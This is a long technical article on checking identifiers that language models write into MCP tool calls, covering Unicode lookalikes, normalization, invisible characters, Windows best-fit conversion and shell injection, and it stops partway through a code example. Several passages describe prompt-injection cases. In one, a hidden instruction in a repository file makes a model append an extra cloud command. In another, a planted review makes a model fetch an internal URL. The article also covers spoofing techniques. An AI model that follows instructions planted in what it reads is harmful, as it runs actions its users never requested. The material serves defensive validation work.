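# Checking identifiers written by language models for Unicode tricks, control characters and injection

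## How a model's text becomes a name that software acts on

An identifier is a string that names one particular thing, such as a file, an account, a git branch or a database table. *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (Davis and Suignard, 2025), a technical standard of the Unicode Consortium, adds the condition that an identifier maps to at most one entity within a given application.

Software now takes identifiers from language models as well as from people and other programs. In a tool call, a model names a tool and fills in its arguments, and software then carries out the request. An argument is often just a short name. If one character is wrong, the software may act on the wrong thing. It may also do something nobody asked for if the name contains characters that some component parses as syntax.

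Suppose a hosting company gives its assistant a tool, `restart_workspace`, that restarts a customer's servers. The tool takes one argument, `workspace`, and a legitimate value is `acme-prod`. Workspace names contain only lowercase Latin letters, digits and hyphens, and are at most 32 characters long. A programmer would write this rule as the regular expression `^[a-z0-9-]{1,32}$`. The square brackets list the permitted characters, the braces set the permitted length, and the caret and dollar sign are meant to pin the pattern to the start and end of the string.

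### From tokens to the sink

Many tools connect to models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server provides the tools, and an MCP client inside the chat application or coding assistant communicates with the server for the model. The client first requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, description and input schema, a machine-readable account of the arguments the tool takes. The model receives only this list. As *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) points out, the model has no access to the code behind the tool, so it cannot determine whether the server will check `workspace` carefully or pass it straight to a shell.

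The model writes its call as tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. `acme-prod` may take several tokens, depending on the model. At this stage only the provider, the company that runs the model, can check anything, which it does by limiting which token may come next. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes this method, called grammar-constrained sampling. When a developer sets `strict` to true on a tool, the model can pick only tokens that keep its output valid under the tool's schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists simple regular expressions as supported, so a provider can in principle enforce a pattern on `workspace` while the model is writing.

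A parser then turns the tokens into a structured object, in which the key `workspace` holds the value `acme-prod`. The parser is separate software and can fail independently of the model. In *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026), which tested 31 models with language tools, the wrong parser silently produced zero calls from models that were emitting them. When parsing works, the client has an ordinary string in memory and may check it. The client may also show the string to the user before sending the call, as MCP recommends.

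Next the client sends the call to the server as JSON, a text format for structured data. In the form that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives, minus some required metadata, the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "restart_workspace",
    "arguments": { "workspace": "acme-prod" }
  }
}
```

A name travels between client and server as part of a longer JSON text, which can be read by anything with access to the traffic, such as a proxy or a web application firewall. These components inspect the text before it is parsed. JSON allows a sender to write a character as an escape, which is a backslash and a `u` followed by four hexadecimal digits. The sequence `\u0430cme-prod` therefore contains only ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters, but parsing turns it into a name that begins with a Cyrillic letter.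 A proxy that scans the request for non-ASCII bytes will not detect that letter. MCP also lets a server have an argument copied into an HTTP header, so that a load balancer can route the request without reading the body. The name then arrives in both the header and the body.

The server parses the JSON and gets a string in its own programming language. Code called the validator then accepts or rejects this argument before the tool uses it. This is the best place on the path for a check, because the validator receives the string that the tool will use, whoever sent it. But a validator may check very little. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* examines a tool that converts web pages to Markdown and checks only that the URL is not empty.

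The string finally reaches the sink, the component that interprets it, such as a shell, database, file system or HTTP library. By then, `acme-prod` is often part of a longer string, such as the path `/srv/workspaces/acme-prod` or a command line, which the sink parses as a whole under its own syntax. The sink can reject an unrecognized name or a command it cannot parse. But once the programmer's code has joined the pieces, the sink has no way to distinguish the programmer's characters from the model's.

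### Where bad names come from

An attacker can get a bad value into `workspace` without access to the server by writing text that the model will read. Using such text to change what the model does is called prompt injection. The text may be in a web page, an email or a support ticket that the model fetches through another tool, and it usually arrives intact. According to *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), 92.3% of the MCP tools examined applied no sanitization between external data and the model's context. One remedy the paper proposes is to return less data. A tool whose caller needs only an identifier or a count should not also return a page of free text.

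*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) traces how such text reaches a sink. One case builds on a flaw that the security firm Snyk documented in `aws-mcp-server`, a server that runs Amazon cloud commands. An attacker hides an instruction in a file in a code repository. A developer adds that file to a coding assistant's context and makes a harmless request for a list of storage buckets. The model writes the correct command but appends a second one, as the file instructs, and the server runs both. The model acts as a confused deputy, a component that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who has none.

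Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also tested attacks on TicketOracle, a concert-ticket assistant they built with a single tool that fetches a URL. In one scenario, the attacker plants a concert review, which the model reads in the tool's result when an ordinary user asks what people thought of the show. The system prompt listed the permitted URL patterns, with an instruction to refuse all others, and the planted review included a claim that the list had a new entry. Llama 3.3 70B fetched the internal address in all ten trials, and the other six models never did. Without the list in the prompt, Llama fetched it in six trials and GPT-oss 120B in five, so the list protected GPT-oss but made Llama more vulnerable. The ten trials ran consecutively in a single conversation, which makes them much less informative than ten separate ones, and the models date from April 2026 or before. GPT-5.2 and Claude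 Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the study, but the attacks were simple, and the researchers did not tune them to each model. Still, Llama's failure in every trial with the list is enough to show that a rule in a prompt cannot substitute for a validator.

An injected value can also pass schema validation, because a string that contains a shell command is still of type string. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) assumes an adversary who can influence only the natural-language input, and in that threat model the agent forwards the attacker's content inside arguments of the correct type.

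Models also get names wrong with no attacker involved, sometimes by guessing. The Uralic tools required a language code, `kpv` for Komi-Zyrian, and the models tried `kv`, `kom`, `komi-zyrian`, `kz`, `kmz` and `kmm` before any of them produced `kpv`. Depending on the model, between 11.5% and 74.5% of the codes named something the tools supported for the given text. All six wrong guesses would pass the pattern for `workspace`, so only a lookup against the list of real codes would catch them.

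It is safer for a model to copy an identifier than to guess it. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) found that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on strings of one repeated character. Given 300 identical characters, Qwen3.5 in one case wrote too many, in another stopped early, and in a third returned nothing. Few identifiers look like that, so the result is mildly reassuring for short ones such as `acme-prod`. Long numeric IDs are riskier to copy because tokenizers can cut a number into several pieces, which makes small changes easy to introduce. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) recommends leaving the exact output of important data to deterministic tools.

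In *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes text values that ended in stray Japanese, Hebrew, Chinese or Cyrillic characters in about 7% of some 55 runs. Around half of the runs had milder junk in the same place, such as a trailing space. All of the output was valid under the schema. Two other posters recognised the problem, but this was not a controlled study and the field held a question in Spanish, not an identifier, so the 7% can't be assumed to apply to workspace names. The same kind of error can still affect them, because `acme-prod` with a trailing space is a different string from `acme-prod`, and a model can produce it without anyone intending harm.

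Models also have to reproduce a growing number of names. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that the July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol. A server that needs to keep track of a shopping basket between calls now creates a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, returns it in a tool result, and relies on the model to pass it back as an ordinary argument.

A wrong name does the most damage when it causes no error. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), a single wrong argument that still satisfied the schema raised the agents' error rate by 22.0 percentage points, and by 44.7 points when the corrupted call ran without an error. This is probably because an error message gives the model something to correct. An MCP server can report a failed input check in the tool result, where the model can read it and try again. This is a reason for validators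 to return an explicit error when they reject a name.

A forged call does not involve the model. The request above is a few lines of JSON, and any program that can reach the server and satisfy its access controls can send it with any value in `workspace`. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that an attacker could exploit a command-injection flaw in Anthropic's git server either by controlling a client or by steering the arguments through prompt injection.

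### Why the server cannot trust the model

A name from a model deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy text the model has read, and the server has no way of knowing what that was. A parsed tool call still looks clean because the JSON is valid, the field names are right, and the request comes from the company's own client. A later component then tends to accept the earlier component's output without an independent check, which Schwarz (2025) calls trust inheritance in *Unvalidated Trust*. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that developers should treat parameters from a model as untrusted input and validate them before any use. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes both unvalidated model output and unvalidated tool input in its definition of command injection.

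Under the Model Context Protocol's security rules, servers MUST "Validate all tool inputs", where the capitals mark an absolute requirement. Clients SHOULD show the inputs to the user, which is only a recommendation. The rules don't specify what validation must include, so a server that tests only for an empty string could arguably claim to comply.

Software still needs to check the names a model writes when the provider enforces a schema. Anthropic lists "No need to validate and retry tool calls" among the benefits of strict mode, and OpenAI's *Structured outputs* makes much the same promise about badly formatted responses. In context, both promises are about types and format: a booking system that expects the number 2 will not get the word "two". Both companies also warn that a refusal or a response cut off at the token limit may not match the schema. If the schema requires only a string,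 any bad name will satisfy it. Adding a pattern to the schema allows considerably fewer names, but the provider enforces that pattern on the model's output, and a forged call does not pass through the provider.

Validating an identifier doesn't establish that the caller is allowed to use it. `acme-prod` can be a valid name for somebody else's workspace. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a shop's chatbot that looked up any order number a visitor typed in and disclosed other customers' email and shipping addresses. The order numbers were all well formed. MCP's guidance for authenticated servers is that a handle "is a name, not a capability", and that the server should check on every call whether the caller may use it.

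### Code points, bytes and lengths

Unicode gives every character a number called a code point, written as `U+` followed by at least four hexadecimal digits. The letter a is U+0061 and the ordinary hyphen is U+002D. Code points run from U+0000 to U+10FFFF. To store or send a string, software encodes its code points as bytes. The web nearly always uses UTF-8, which takes one byte for each ASCII character and two to four for every other character. Latin a is the byte 61 in hexadecimal. Cyrillic а, U+0430, looks the same in most fonts but takes two bytes, D0 B0.

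Each code point also has a general category, which identifies the kind of character it is. The code Ll stands for lowercase letters, Nd for decimal digits, Pd for dashes, Mn for marks such as accents that attach to the letter before them, Cc for control characters and Cf for invisible formatting characters. Unicode also assigns characters to scripts such as Latin, Cyrillic or Han, and gives the script value Common to characters that many writing systems share. `acme-prod` consists of eight Latin letters of category Ll and one Common character of category Pd.

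Many regular expression engines can test for these properties. The developer who found stray Japanese in Spanish text used such a test to discard any response containing a script the application never legitimately produces. The developer had to allow Greek because the application deals with nutrition and its text often includes "μg".

Some characters have more than one spelling. The letter ü can be one code point, U+00FC, or two, a plain u followed by a combining diaeresis, U+0308. Normalization rewrites such variants into a standard form:

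- NFC composes. It turns u + U+0308 into U+00FC.
- NFD decomposes. It turns U+00FC into u + U+0308.
- NFKC composes as well, and also replaces many characters that Unicode treats as variants of others. It turns the fullwidth letter ａ, U+FF41, which Japanese typography uses, into the ordinary a. NFC leaves the fullwidth letter alone.

Davis and Suignard treat the two spellings of ü as equivalent when they test whether an identifier's characters are permissible, but software that compares raw code points treats names that differ only in that spelling as different.

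Programming languages measure the length of a string in different units. UTF-16, an alternative to UTF-8, stores code points up to U+FFFF in one 16-bit unit and higher ones in two. JavaScript and Java count these units, Python counts code points, and Go's built-in length function counts bytes.

| String | Code points | UTF-16 units | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `acme-prod` | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| `acmé-prod`, with é as U+00E9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
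| `acmé-prod`, with é as e + U+0301 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| `acme-🚀` | 6 | 7 | 9 |

A limit of 32 can therefore mean three different lengths, and a name that passes the validator may be too long for the database column behind it. Names made only of the characters in the `workspace` pattern don't have this problem, because an ASCII character counts as one under every method.

### Five classes of character

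Most of the trouble comes from five classes of character. They overlap a little: most direction controls, for instance, are also default-ignorable.

| Class | Example | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Confusable: looks like another character | Cyrillic а, U+0430 | A user approves what looks like `acme-prod`, and the server receives another name |
| Default-ignorable: normally displays as nothing | Zero-width space, U+200B | Two names look identical, and a comparison with a list of forbidden names finds no match |
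| Bidirectional control: changes the direction in which nearby text is displayed | Right-to-left override, U+202E | The name on screen reads in a different order from the name in memory |
| Control character: a non-printing code | Newline, U+000A | One log entry or command becomes two |
| Metacharacter: a sink reads it as syntax | Semicolon, U+003B | A shell ends the intended command and starts another |

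Confusables, default-ignorable characters and bidirectional controls mainly deceive people. Davis and Suignard observe that a person may find it very hard to distinguish character sequences that a machine easily tells apart, and their standard is meant to reduce that difficulty. A server treats `acme-prod` with a Cyrillic а as an unknown workspace, so the call fails. Real harm occurs only if someone has already registered the lookalike name or if the tool creates whatever name it receives.

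Control characters and metacharacters change what a program does without deceiving anyone. A semicolon in an argument is plainly visible, but often nobody looks at the argument. A lookalike character can also become a metacharacter. NFKC normalization converts the harmless fullwidth semicolon, U+FF1B, into the ordinary one, so if a component normalizes the string after the validator has accepted it, the shell receives a semicolon that works as syntax.

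A company that chooses its own workspace names can permit only 37 characters and refuse the rest of Unicode, which in principle handles nearly everything in the table. A tool that opens users' files cannot do this, because people name their files in Persian and Japanese. The hyphen, one of the 37, still needs checking because the pattern allows a name to begin with one, and many command-line programs read a leading hyphen as the start of an option.

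## Lookalike letters and Unicode normalization

A tool that cannot restrict names to the 37 characters of the `workspace` pattern needs another way to catch a name that only looks like `acme-prod`. Comparing code points does not reveal the resemblance, because Latin a and Cyrillic а have different code points. Normalization does not help either, because NFC and NFKC both leave Cyrillic а unchanged. *Visually confusable characters (5)*, a 2014 mailing-list message, explains that these forms exist to merge duplicate encodings, not lookalikes.

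Davis and Suignard's standard, usually called UTS 39, has a test for this case. Josh Hadley and Roozbeh Pournader edited version 18.0, dated August 2026.

### Comparing skeletons

The test turns each name into a skeleton, a string in which one representative replaces all the characters that look like it. The representatives come from `confusables.txt`, a table that the Unicode Consortium maintains. UTS 39 calls them prototypes. The prototype of Cyrillic а is Latin a, and a prototype can be longer than one character: that of œ is the pair oe. To compare two names, a program does the following:

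1. Convert each name to NFD, which separates accents from their letters.
2. Remove default-ignorable characters.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype. A character with no entry in the table is its own prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again, since the replacements can bring in accents of their own.
5. Compare the two skeletons. If they are identical, the names are confusable.

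If a name contains right-to-left letters or direction controls, the program must first put its characters in display order.

| Name | After steps 1 and 2 | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|
| `acme-prod` | `acme-prod` | `acrne-prod` |
| `аcme-prod`, with Cyrillic а | `аcme-prod`, still with Cyrillic а | `acrne-prod` |
| `acme-prod` with a zero-width space before the hyphen | `acme-prod` | `acrne-prod` |
| `acmé-prod` | `acme` + U+0301 + `-prod` | `acrne` + U+0301 + `-prod` |

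The first three names are confusable with each other, and `acmé-prod` is not, because its accent survives.

The odd spelling comes from the letter m, whose prototype is rn. This matters to the hosting company because `acrne-prod`, typed with an ordinary r and n, has the same skeleton as `acme-prod` and satisfies the `workspace` pattern. The names `acme-prod-1` and `acme-prod-l` also share a skeleton, since the prototype of the digit 1 is the letter l. A list of 37 permitted characters blocks none of these names, so skeletons are useful to a tool that creates workspaces even if it accepts only ASCII.

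The entry that maps m to rn also causes false rejects. `modem-lab` and `modern-lab` both reduce to `rnodern-lab`, so once a customer has taken one name, nobody else can register the other. *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, a survey by paultendo, the developer of a name-checking library, reports that the chat server Ergo deletes the entry for m to reduce false positives. A server that does this accepts `acrne-prod` even if `acme-prod` is taken. Ergo also folds upper and lower case together after it computes the skeleton. That catches `acme-pr0d`, which the plain test misses because the prototype of the digit 0 is a capital O.

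Skeletons are useful only for comparison. A server that replaced a model's output with its skeleton would turn a request for `acme-prod` into one for `acrne-prod`, which may be somebody else's workspace. Davis and Suignard compare a skeleton to a hash code. A character's prototype can change between versions of Unicode, so a server that stores skeletons has to recompute them all when it upgrades. Two systems can exchange skeletons only if both use the same version.

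### Why a word wholly in Cyrillic passes

The skeleton test needs a second name to compare with. A server that has only one name can use the script-based tests that UTS 39 also defines.

Each character has a set of scripts in which people use it. For Cyrillic а, the set contains only Cyrillic. For Latin c, it contains Latin and a combined writing system, Traditional Han with Latin. Hyphens and ASCII digits count as members of every script. The resolved script set of a string is the intersection of its characters' sets. If the intersection is empty, the string is mixed-script; otherwise it is single-script. `аcme-prod`, written with a Cyrillic а, is mixed-script because the sets for а and c have no script in common.

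Suppose a customer has a workspace called `scope`. Cyrillic has a lookalike for each of the five letters, so an attacker can write `ѕсоре` as U+0455, U+0441, U+043E, U+0440 and U+0435. Every character is Cyrillic, so the name passes the single-script test, which detects only mixed scripts. Letters from Unicode's mathematical alphabets, such as the sans-serif ones in "𝖢𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾", also pass because Unicode gives them the script value Common, which is compatible with every script.

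UTS 39 sorts confusable pairs into classes with the same sets:

- Single-script confusables have at least one script in common, like `acme-prod` and `acrne-prod`.
- Mixed-script confusables have none in common, like `acme-prod` and its copy with a Cyrillic а.
- Whole-script confusables are mixed-script confusables in which each name on its own is single-script, like `scope` and `ѕсоре`.

The standard also defines six restriction levels, from which an application can choose the strictest one its users can live with. Each level admits everything that the level above it in this table admits:

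| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. ASCII-Only | ASCII characters | `acme-prod` |
| 2. Single Script | Any one script | `acmé-prod`, and `ѕсоре` in Cyrillic |
| 3. Highly Restrictive | Latin together with the Japanese, Korean or Chinese scripts | `acme-テスト` |
| 4. Moderately Restrictive | Latin with one other widely used script, except Cyrillic and Greek | `acme-ทดสอบ` |
| 5. Minimally Restrictive | Any mixture of scripts | `аcme-prod` with Cyrillic а |
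| 6. Unrestricted | Characters outside the identifier profile | `ａcme-prod` with fullwidth ａ |

The identifier profile is a list of characters that Davis and Suignard consider suitable for names. It leaves out, among others, default-ignorable characters, rare and obsolete letters, and every character that cannot occur in NFKC text. An application can add characters to the profile if it documents them.

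A server that stops at level 4 refuses the mixed `аcme-prod` but accepts the Cyrillic `ѕсоре`. Only level 1 refuses both, and a file tool for Russian users can't adopt level 1. UTS 39 describes a search for whole-script confusables that takes a single name and checks whether any string in another script has the same skeleton. Latin and Cyrillic share so many shapes that this search flags many ordinary words. The standard's example is "circle", whose Cyrillic lookalike is suspicious in a `.com` address but unremarkable under Russia's `.рф`. Most tool arguments lack such context, so it is usually better to compare a new name's skeleton with those of existing names, which catches `ѕсоре` whenever `scope` already exists.

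Digits need a separate test. The Bengali digit four, ৪, looks like an 8, so a person may read `tenant-৪` as tenant 8, while Python's `int` function converts the digit to 4. The name mixes Latin with one other widely used script, so it passes at level 4. UTS 39 recommends refusing names that mix digits from different number systems. That rule would stop `tenant-1৪` but not `tenant-৪`, whose only digit is Bengali.

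### Gaps in the table

The skeleton test finds only the lookalikes listed in the table, which has roughly 6,565 entries in Unicode 16.0. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared images of characters and found 793 lookalikes missing from the table. Most are weak matches. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, 526 scored between 0.70 and 0.80, and only 21 scored 0.95 or more. Nearly half resemble l, i or j, which are little more than vertical strokes.

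The table covers groups of letters unevenly. It can map one character to a sequence, as it does for m and rn, but it can't record that two sequences look alike. Davis and Suignard give the example of the Tamil word *shri*, which can be written with two different sequences that look identical on some very common platforms. *Issue with the json file*, michaelbutler's bug report about a copy of the table, lists rn as the only entry for m and vv as the only entry for w. In *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*, paultendo writes that the table omits two lookalike pairs, cl and d and rn and m, but is wrong about the second pair.

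The table also treats some characters as alike that few readers would confuse, because the method requires X and Z to match if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z. For example, the Turkish dotless ı matches an ordinary i because the two look the same with an accent. Resemblance also depends on the font, and the Consortium's contributors judged it mostly from the fonts that operating systems use in their interfaces. A chat window or terminal may use a different font.

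### What Unicode 18.0 changed

*The Unicode Standard* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) reached version 18.0 on 16 September 2026. *Unicode 18.0 Beta Review Opens for Feedback* (Constable, 2026) had announced "significant revisions" to `confusables.txt`. The rules for using that file hardly changed. *Unicode 18.0.0 (DRAFT)* (Unicode Consortium, 2026) mentions only a clarified term and the removal of outdated text from UTS 39.

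Most of the visible changes to the table are deletions. According to the Unicode Consortium's *BETA Unicode 18.0.0*, the editors removed many lines for characters that never appear in NFD text. Those lines never had any effect, because step 1 of the skeleton test replaces such characters before the program consults the table. Examples in *UTC #186 properties feedback & recommendations* (Scherer and Hadley, 2026) include the Kelvin sign (U+212A), which NFD turns into an ordinary K, and the Greek question mark (U+037E), which NFD turns into a semicolon.

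Scherer and Hadley write that the deletions have no effect on the confusability algorithm. That is true for programs that follow every step, but some skip step 1. The Python library `confusable_homoglyphs`, for instance, looks up each raw character in its copy of the table. When such a library moves to the 18.0 data, it will no longer find an entry for the Kelvin sign or the Greek question mark. Its maintainers can prevent this by converting the text to NFD before the lookup.

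The editors also processed part of a large backlog of public corrections and additions. Contributors to a Unicode project on languages and regions had been typing dandas, the vertical strokes that end sentences in many Indian scripts, where the software expected the ASCII bar `|`. The table now maps 14 single dandas and similar signs to `|`, and 11 double ones to `||`. These mappings concern only appearance, and a shell does not treat a danda as a pipe. Another addition listed by Scherer and Hadley maps the double accent of the Hungarian letter ő to two single accents, which changes the skeleton of every name containing that letter. A server that stored such skeletons under Unicode 17.0 and computes new ones under 18.0 will miss matches until it rebuilds the old ones.

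### Normalizing after the check

A validator that merely forbids semicolons, instead of listing the permitted characters, misses the fullwidth semicolon that a later NFKC step turns into an ordinary one. In Python:

```python
import unicodedata

name = "acme-prod\uFF1Bx"
";" in name                                  # False
";" in unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", name)   # True
```

The later normalization step can have a harmless purpose. A database layer may normalize text so that searches find more matches, or a programmer may add normalization so that `ａcme-prod`, typed on a Japanese keyboard, works like `acme-prod`.

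Many other characters behave in the same way. The following are useful test inputs:

| Character | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| Fullwidth semicolon, U+FF1B | Unchanged | `;` |
| Fullwidth solidus, U+FF0F | Unchanged | `/` |
| Small asterisk, U+FE61 | Unchanged | `*` |
| Two dot leader, U+2025 | Unchanged | `..` |
| Arabic ligature, U+FDFA | Unchanged | 18 characters, including 3 spaces |
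| Greek question mark, U+037E | `;` | `;` |
| Greek varia, U+1FEF | A backtick | A backtick |

The problem dates back to at least 2005, when the small asterisk appeared in a mailing-list message, *GCS Spoofing*. Unicode classes the Arabic ligature as a letter, so a rule that permits only letters will accept it. A length limit that counts it as one character will also accept it. After NFKC normalization, however, the name contains spaces and may exceed the limit.

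NFC, like NFKC, turns the two Greek characters into characters that a shell treats as syntax, so using NFC instead of NFKC does not remove the risk. One of them becomes a backtick, which marks a command whose output the shell should insert.

The check has to examine the name in the form the sink will receive. But all the normalization forms leave ASCII text unchanged, so a value that matches `^[a-z0-9-]{1,32}$` in full stays the same whatever normalization a later component applies.

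### A conversion that changed its own output

Normalizing before the check is not enough if a later component normalizes the name again and gets a different result. Many systems have a canonicalization function, which converts every accepted spelling of a name into one standard spelling. This function should be idempotent, meaning that applying it a second time changes nothing.

Spotify's canonicalization function could change a username again when run a second time, and in 2013 attackers used this to take over accounts. As paultendo recounts the case, an attacker who wanted the account `bigbird` registered the name ᴮᴵᴳᴮᴵᴿᴰ, in raised capitals such as U+1D2E. The function turned this into `BIGBIRD`, which differed from the victim's name, so the registration went through. The attacker then requested a password reset for the new account. During the reset the function ran again and turned `BIGBIRD`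 into `bigbird`, so the reset applied to the victim's account.

The function came from Twisted, a Python networking library. It lowercased a name and then applied NFKC. Lowercasing leaves raised capitals unchanged, and NFKC then turns them into ordinary capitals, which become lowercase only if the function runs again. The bug appeared after a Python upgrade changed how characters newer than Unicode 3.2 were handled. A team could therefore have tested the function thoroughly and still acquired the bug later without changing its own code.

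The same fault in the hosting company's server would look like this:

```python
def canonical(name):
    return unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", name.lower())

canonical("\u1D2Ccme-prod")              # "Acme-prod"
canonical(canonical("\u1D2Ccme-prod"))   # "acme-prod"
```

U+1D2C is a raised capital A. If the server checks ownership after one pass but looks up the workspace after two, it checks one name and restarts the workspace with another. Applying NFKC before lowercasing fixes this example. For a more general safeguard, the team can write a test that runs the function twice on every Unicode character and fails if the two results differ. They should repeat the test after each upgrade of the language or its libraries. The skeleton transformation is also meant to be idempotent, but it was not always so before version 7.0 because of problems in producing the tables.

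### Best-fit conversion on Windows

Windows can change a name even when no program has asked for normalization. Many Windows functions have two versions, one for UTF-16 and one for an older character set called a code page, which covers only some languages. When a program calls the older version, Windows converts the text and may replace a character that the code page lacks with one that resembles it. This replacement is called best-fit conversion. For example, the Western European code page has no ā, so `ācme-prod` becomes `acme-prod`. Best-fit conversion makes different replacements from NFKC, which keeps ā, so a validator can't predict the result by applying NFKC.

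Orange Tsai and Splitline Huang (2025), in *WorstFit*, showed how attackers can exploit these conversions. Under several code pages, the fullwidth quotation mark, U+FF02, becomes an ordinary quotation mark. A program may put a value in quotation marks as a precaution before passing it to a second program. If the second program reads its command line through the older functions, a fullwidth mark inside the value is converted and ends the quotation early, and the rest of the value becomes extra arguments. On Japanese systems, the yen sign, U+00A5, becomes a backslash, which separates folders in a Windows path.

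Tsai had already reported a case in PHP in June 2024. PHP had a check that stopped web requests from supplying command-line options, which begin with a hyphen. The check let through a soft hyphen (U+00AD), which Windows then converted into an ordinary hyphen on systems set to Chinese or Japanese.

Best-fit conversion is awkward because it can happen in somebody else's program. The server's code may handle Unicode correctly but start an older command-line tool that does not. Programmers who control the receiving program can switch it to the UTF-16 functions. Others can restrict the value to ASCII, which the conversion does not change.

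### Where NFKC and the table disagree

A server that uses both NFKC and the confusables table meets a further difficulty, because the two sometimes send the same character to different places. The long s, ſ (U+017F), is a form of s found in eighteenth-century printing. NFKC turns it into s, the letter it stands for, while the table gives it the prototype f, the letter it looks like. paultendo, in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, compared the two on Unicode 16.0 data, ignoring case, and found these conflicts:

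| Characters | Number | Table | NFKC, then lowercase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s | 1 | f | s |
| Capital I in mathematical and other styles | 16 | l | i |
| Digit 0 in such styles | 7 | o | 0 |
| Digit 1 in such styles | 7 | l | 1 |

Not all 31 characters cause a problem in the full skeleton test. An ordinary 0 has the same prototype as a bold mathematical 0, and an ordinary 1 has the same prototype as a bold 1, so each of the 14 digits has the same skeleton whether or not NFKC runs first. The same is true of the 16 forms of I, unless the server also lowercases the name before computing the skeleton. Only the long s always gets a different skeleton when NFKC runs first.

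If the workspace `acme-staging` exists and a model sends the server a request to create `acme-ſtaging`, the new name has the skeleton `acrne-ftaging` and the existing one has `acrne-staging`, so the skeleton test reports no clash. If the database then applies NFKC, the new workspace receives the name of the existing one. In the second article, paultendo withdrew an earlier claim that the table's 31 entries were wrong, since they are sound judgments of how the characters look, and argued that they let no spoof through. That argument holds for a program that refuses every character with an entry in the table, but not for one that compares skeletons and normalizes afterwards.

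To find out how programs combine the two steps, paultendo surveyed twelve systems:

| Normalization before the confusables check | Systems |
|---|---|
| NFD | UTS 39 itself; the ICU software library; the Chromium browser; the C library libu8ident; Ergo |
| NFC | The compiler for the Rust programming language |
| None | `confusable_homoglyphs`; django-registration, for website sign-ups; dnstwist, which generates lookalike domains; Firefox |
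| Normalization as a separate stage | Ethereum Name Service; Python |

None of the twelve surveyed feeds NFKC output straight into the lookup. Rust's developers decided against NFKC because it would merge symbols that mathematicians want to keep apart, such as two forms of pi. The sample contains fewer than twelve independent implementations of the lookup, because one of the twelve is the standard itself, Chromium uses ICU, django-registration uses `confusable_homoglyphs`, and Firefox applies script restrictions without computing skeletons. Still, the survey shows that a developer who puts NFKC in front of the table can't count on an established implementation having dealt with the conflict between the two.

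paultendo's library has a reduced table for developers who do want that order. It omits the 31 conflicting entries and 766 others that NFKC makes unnecessary, and adds 8 that the Consortium's table lacks, for a total of 613 entries. The unreduced version has about 1,400 entries, all for characters that resemble a Latin letter or a digit. Using the reduced table without NFKC would leave most of the omitted characters undetected.

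The conflict almost certainly persists in Unicode 18.0. The Unicode Consortium's stability policy forbids changes to how existing characters normalize, including under NFKC, and the Consortium's file of exceptions has six entries. The 18.0 deletions affected only characters that NFD replaces. NFD changes none of the 31 characters, and none of them is among the removals that Scherer and Hadley list. The total may have grown, because Unicode keeps adding styled letters and digits. Three of the 31, an outlined I, 0 and 1, were new in version 16.0.

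Version 19.0 may bring some clarification. In its November 2026 list of actions, the Unicode Consortium (2026) plans to add a section to UTS 39 on the "Scope and Non-Goals of the Confusables Data" and to require NFC instead of NFKC for the part of an email address before the @ sign.

A server can avoid the conflict now by rejecting every character that NFKC would change, which covers all 31. The UTS 39 identifier profile excludes these characters, and the `workspace` pattern rejects them too, as long as it is case-sensitive. In some regular expression engines, a case-insensitive `[a-z]` matches the long s because its capital is S.

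## Invisible characters and direction controls

The skeleton test discards default-ignorable characters, but an ordinary string comparison counts them. A name containing them can therefore look exactly like `acme-prod` and still be a different string. Most of these characters have a legitimate purpose, described in *Special Areas and Format Characters*, a chapter of the Unicode Consortium's Unicode Standard.

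| Character | Code points | Purpose | Effect inside an identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | U+200B | Marks a possible line break in languages without visible spaces, such as Thai and Khmer | The name no longer matches the one it looks like |
| Zero-width non-joiner and joiner | U+200C, U+200D | Separate or connect neighbouring letters | Nothing visible between Latin letters, but sometimes a different word in Persian |
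| Soft hyphen | U+00AD | Marks where a word may break across lines | Invisible in mid-line, usually a hyphen at a line break |
| Word joiner | U+2060 | Prevents a line break | Two names look identical |
| Byte order mark | U+FEFF | Shows at the start of a file how its bytes are arranged | The first name in the file fails to match |
| Variation selectors | U+FE00–U+FE0F, U+E0100–U+E01EF | Choose a variant of the preceding character, such as a colour emoji | No visible change after most characters |
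| Tags | U+E0000–U+E007F | Once marked the language of a text, now help to encode a few flag emoji | Can hide a copy of any ASCII text |
| Direction controls | U+061C, U+200E–U+200F, U+202A–U+202E, U+2066–U+2069 | Arrange text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left scripts | Letters may appear in a different order from the stored one |

The `workspace` pattern allows none of these characters. They are a problem for tools that accept a wider range of names, and for people who read a name before a validator checks it.

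### Failed lookups and duplicate names

Suppose a support page contains `acme-prod` with a zero-width space before the hyphen, perhaps so that a long line can wrap. A model copies the name into a tool call, and the tool receives ten code points instead of nine. The usual ways of tidying a string don't help:

```python
import unicodedata

name = "acme\u200b-prod"
name == "acme-prod"                                  # False
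unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", name) == "acme-prod"   # False
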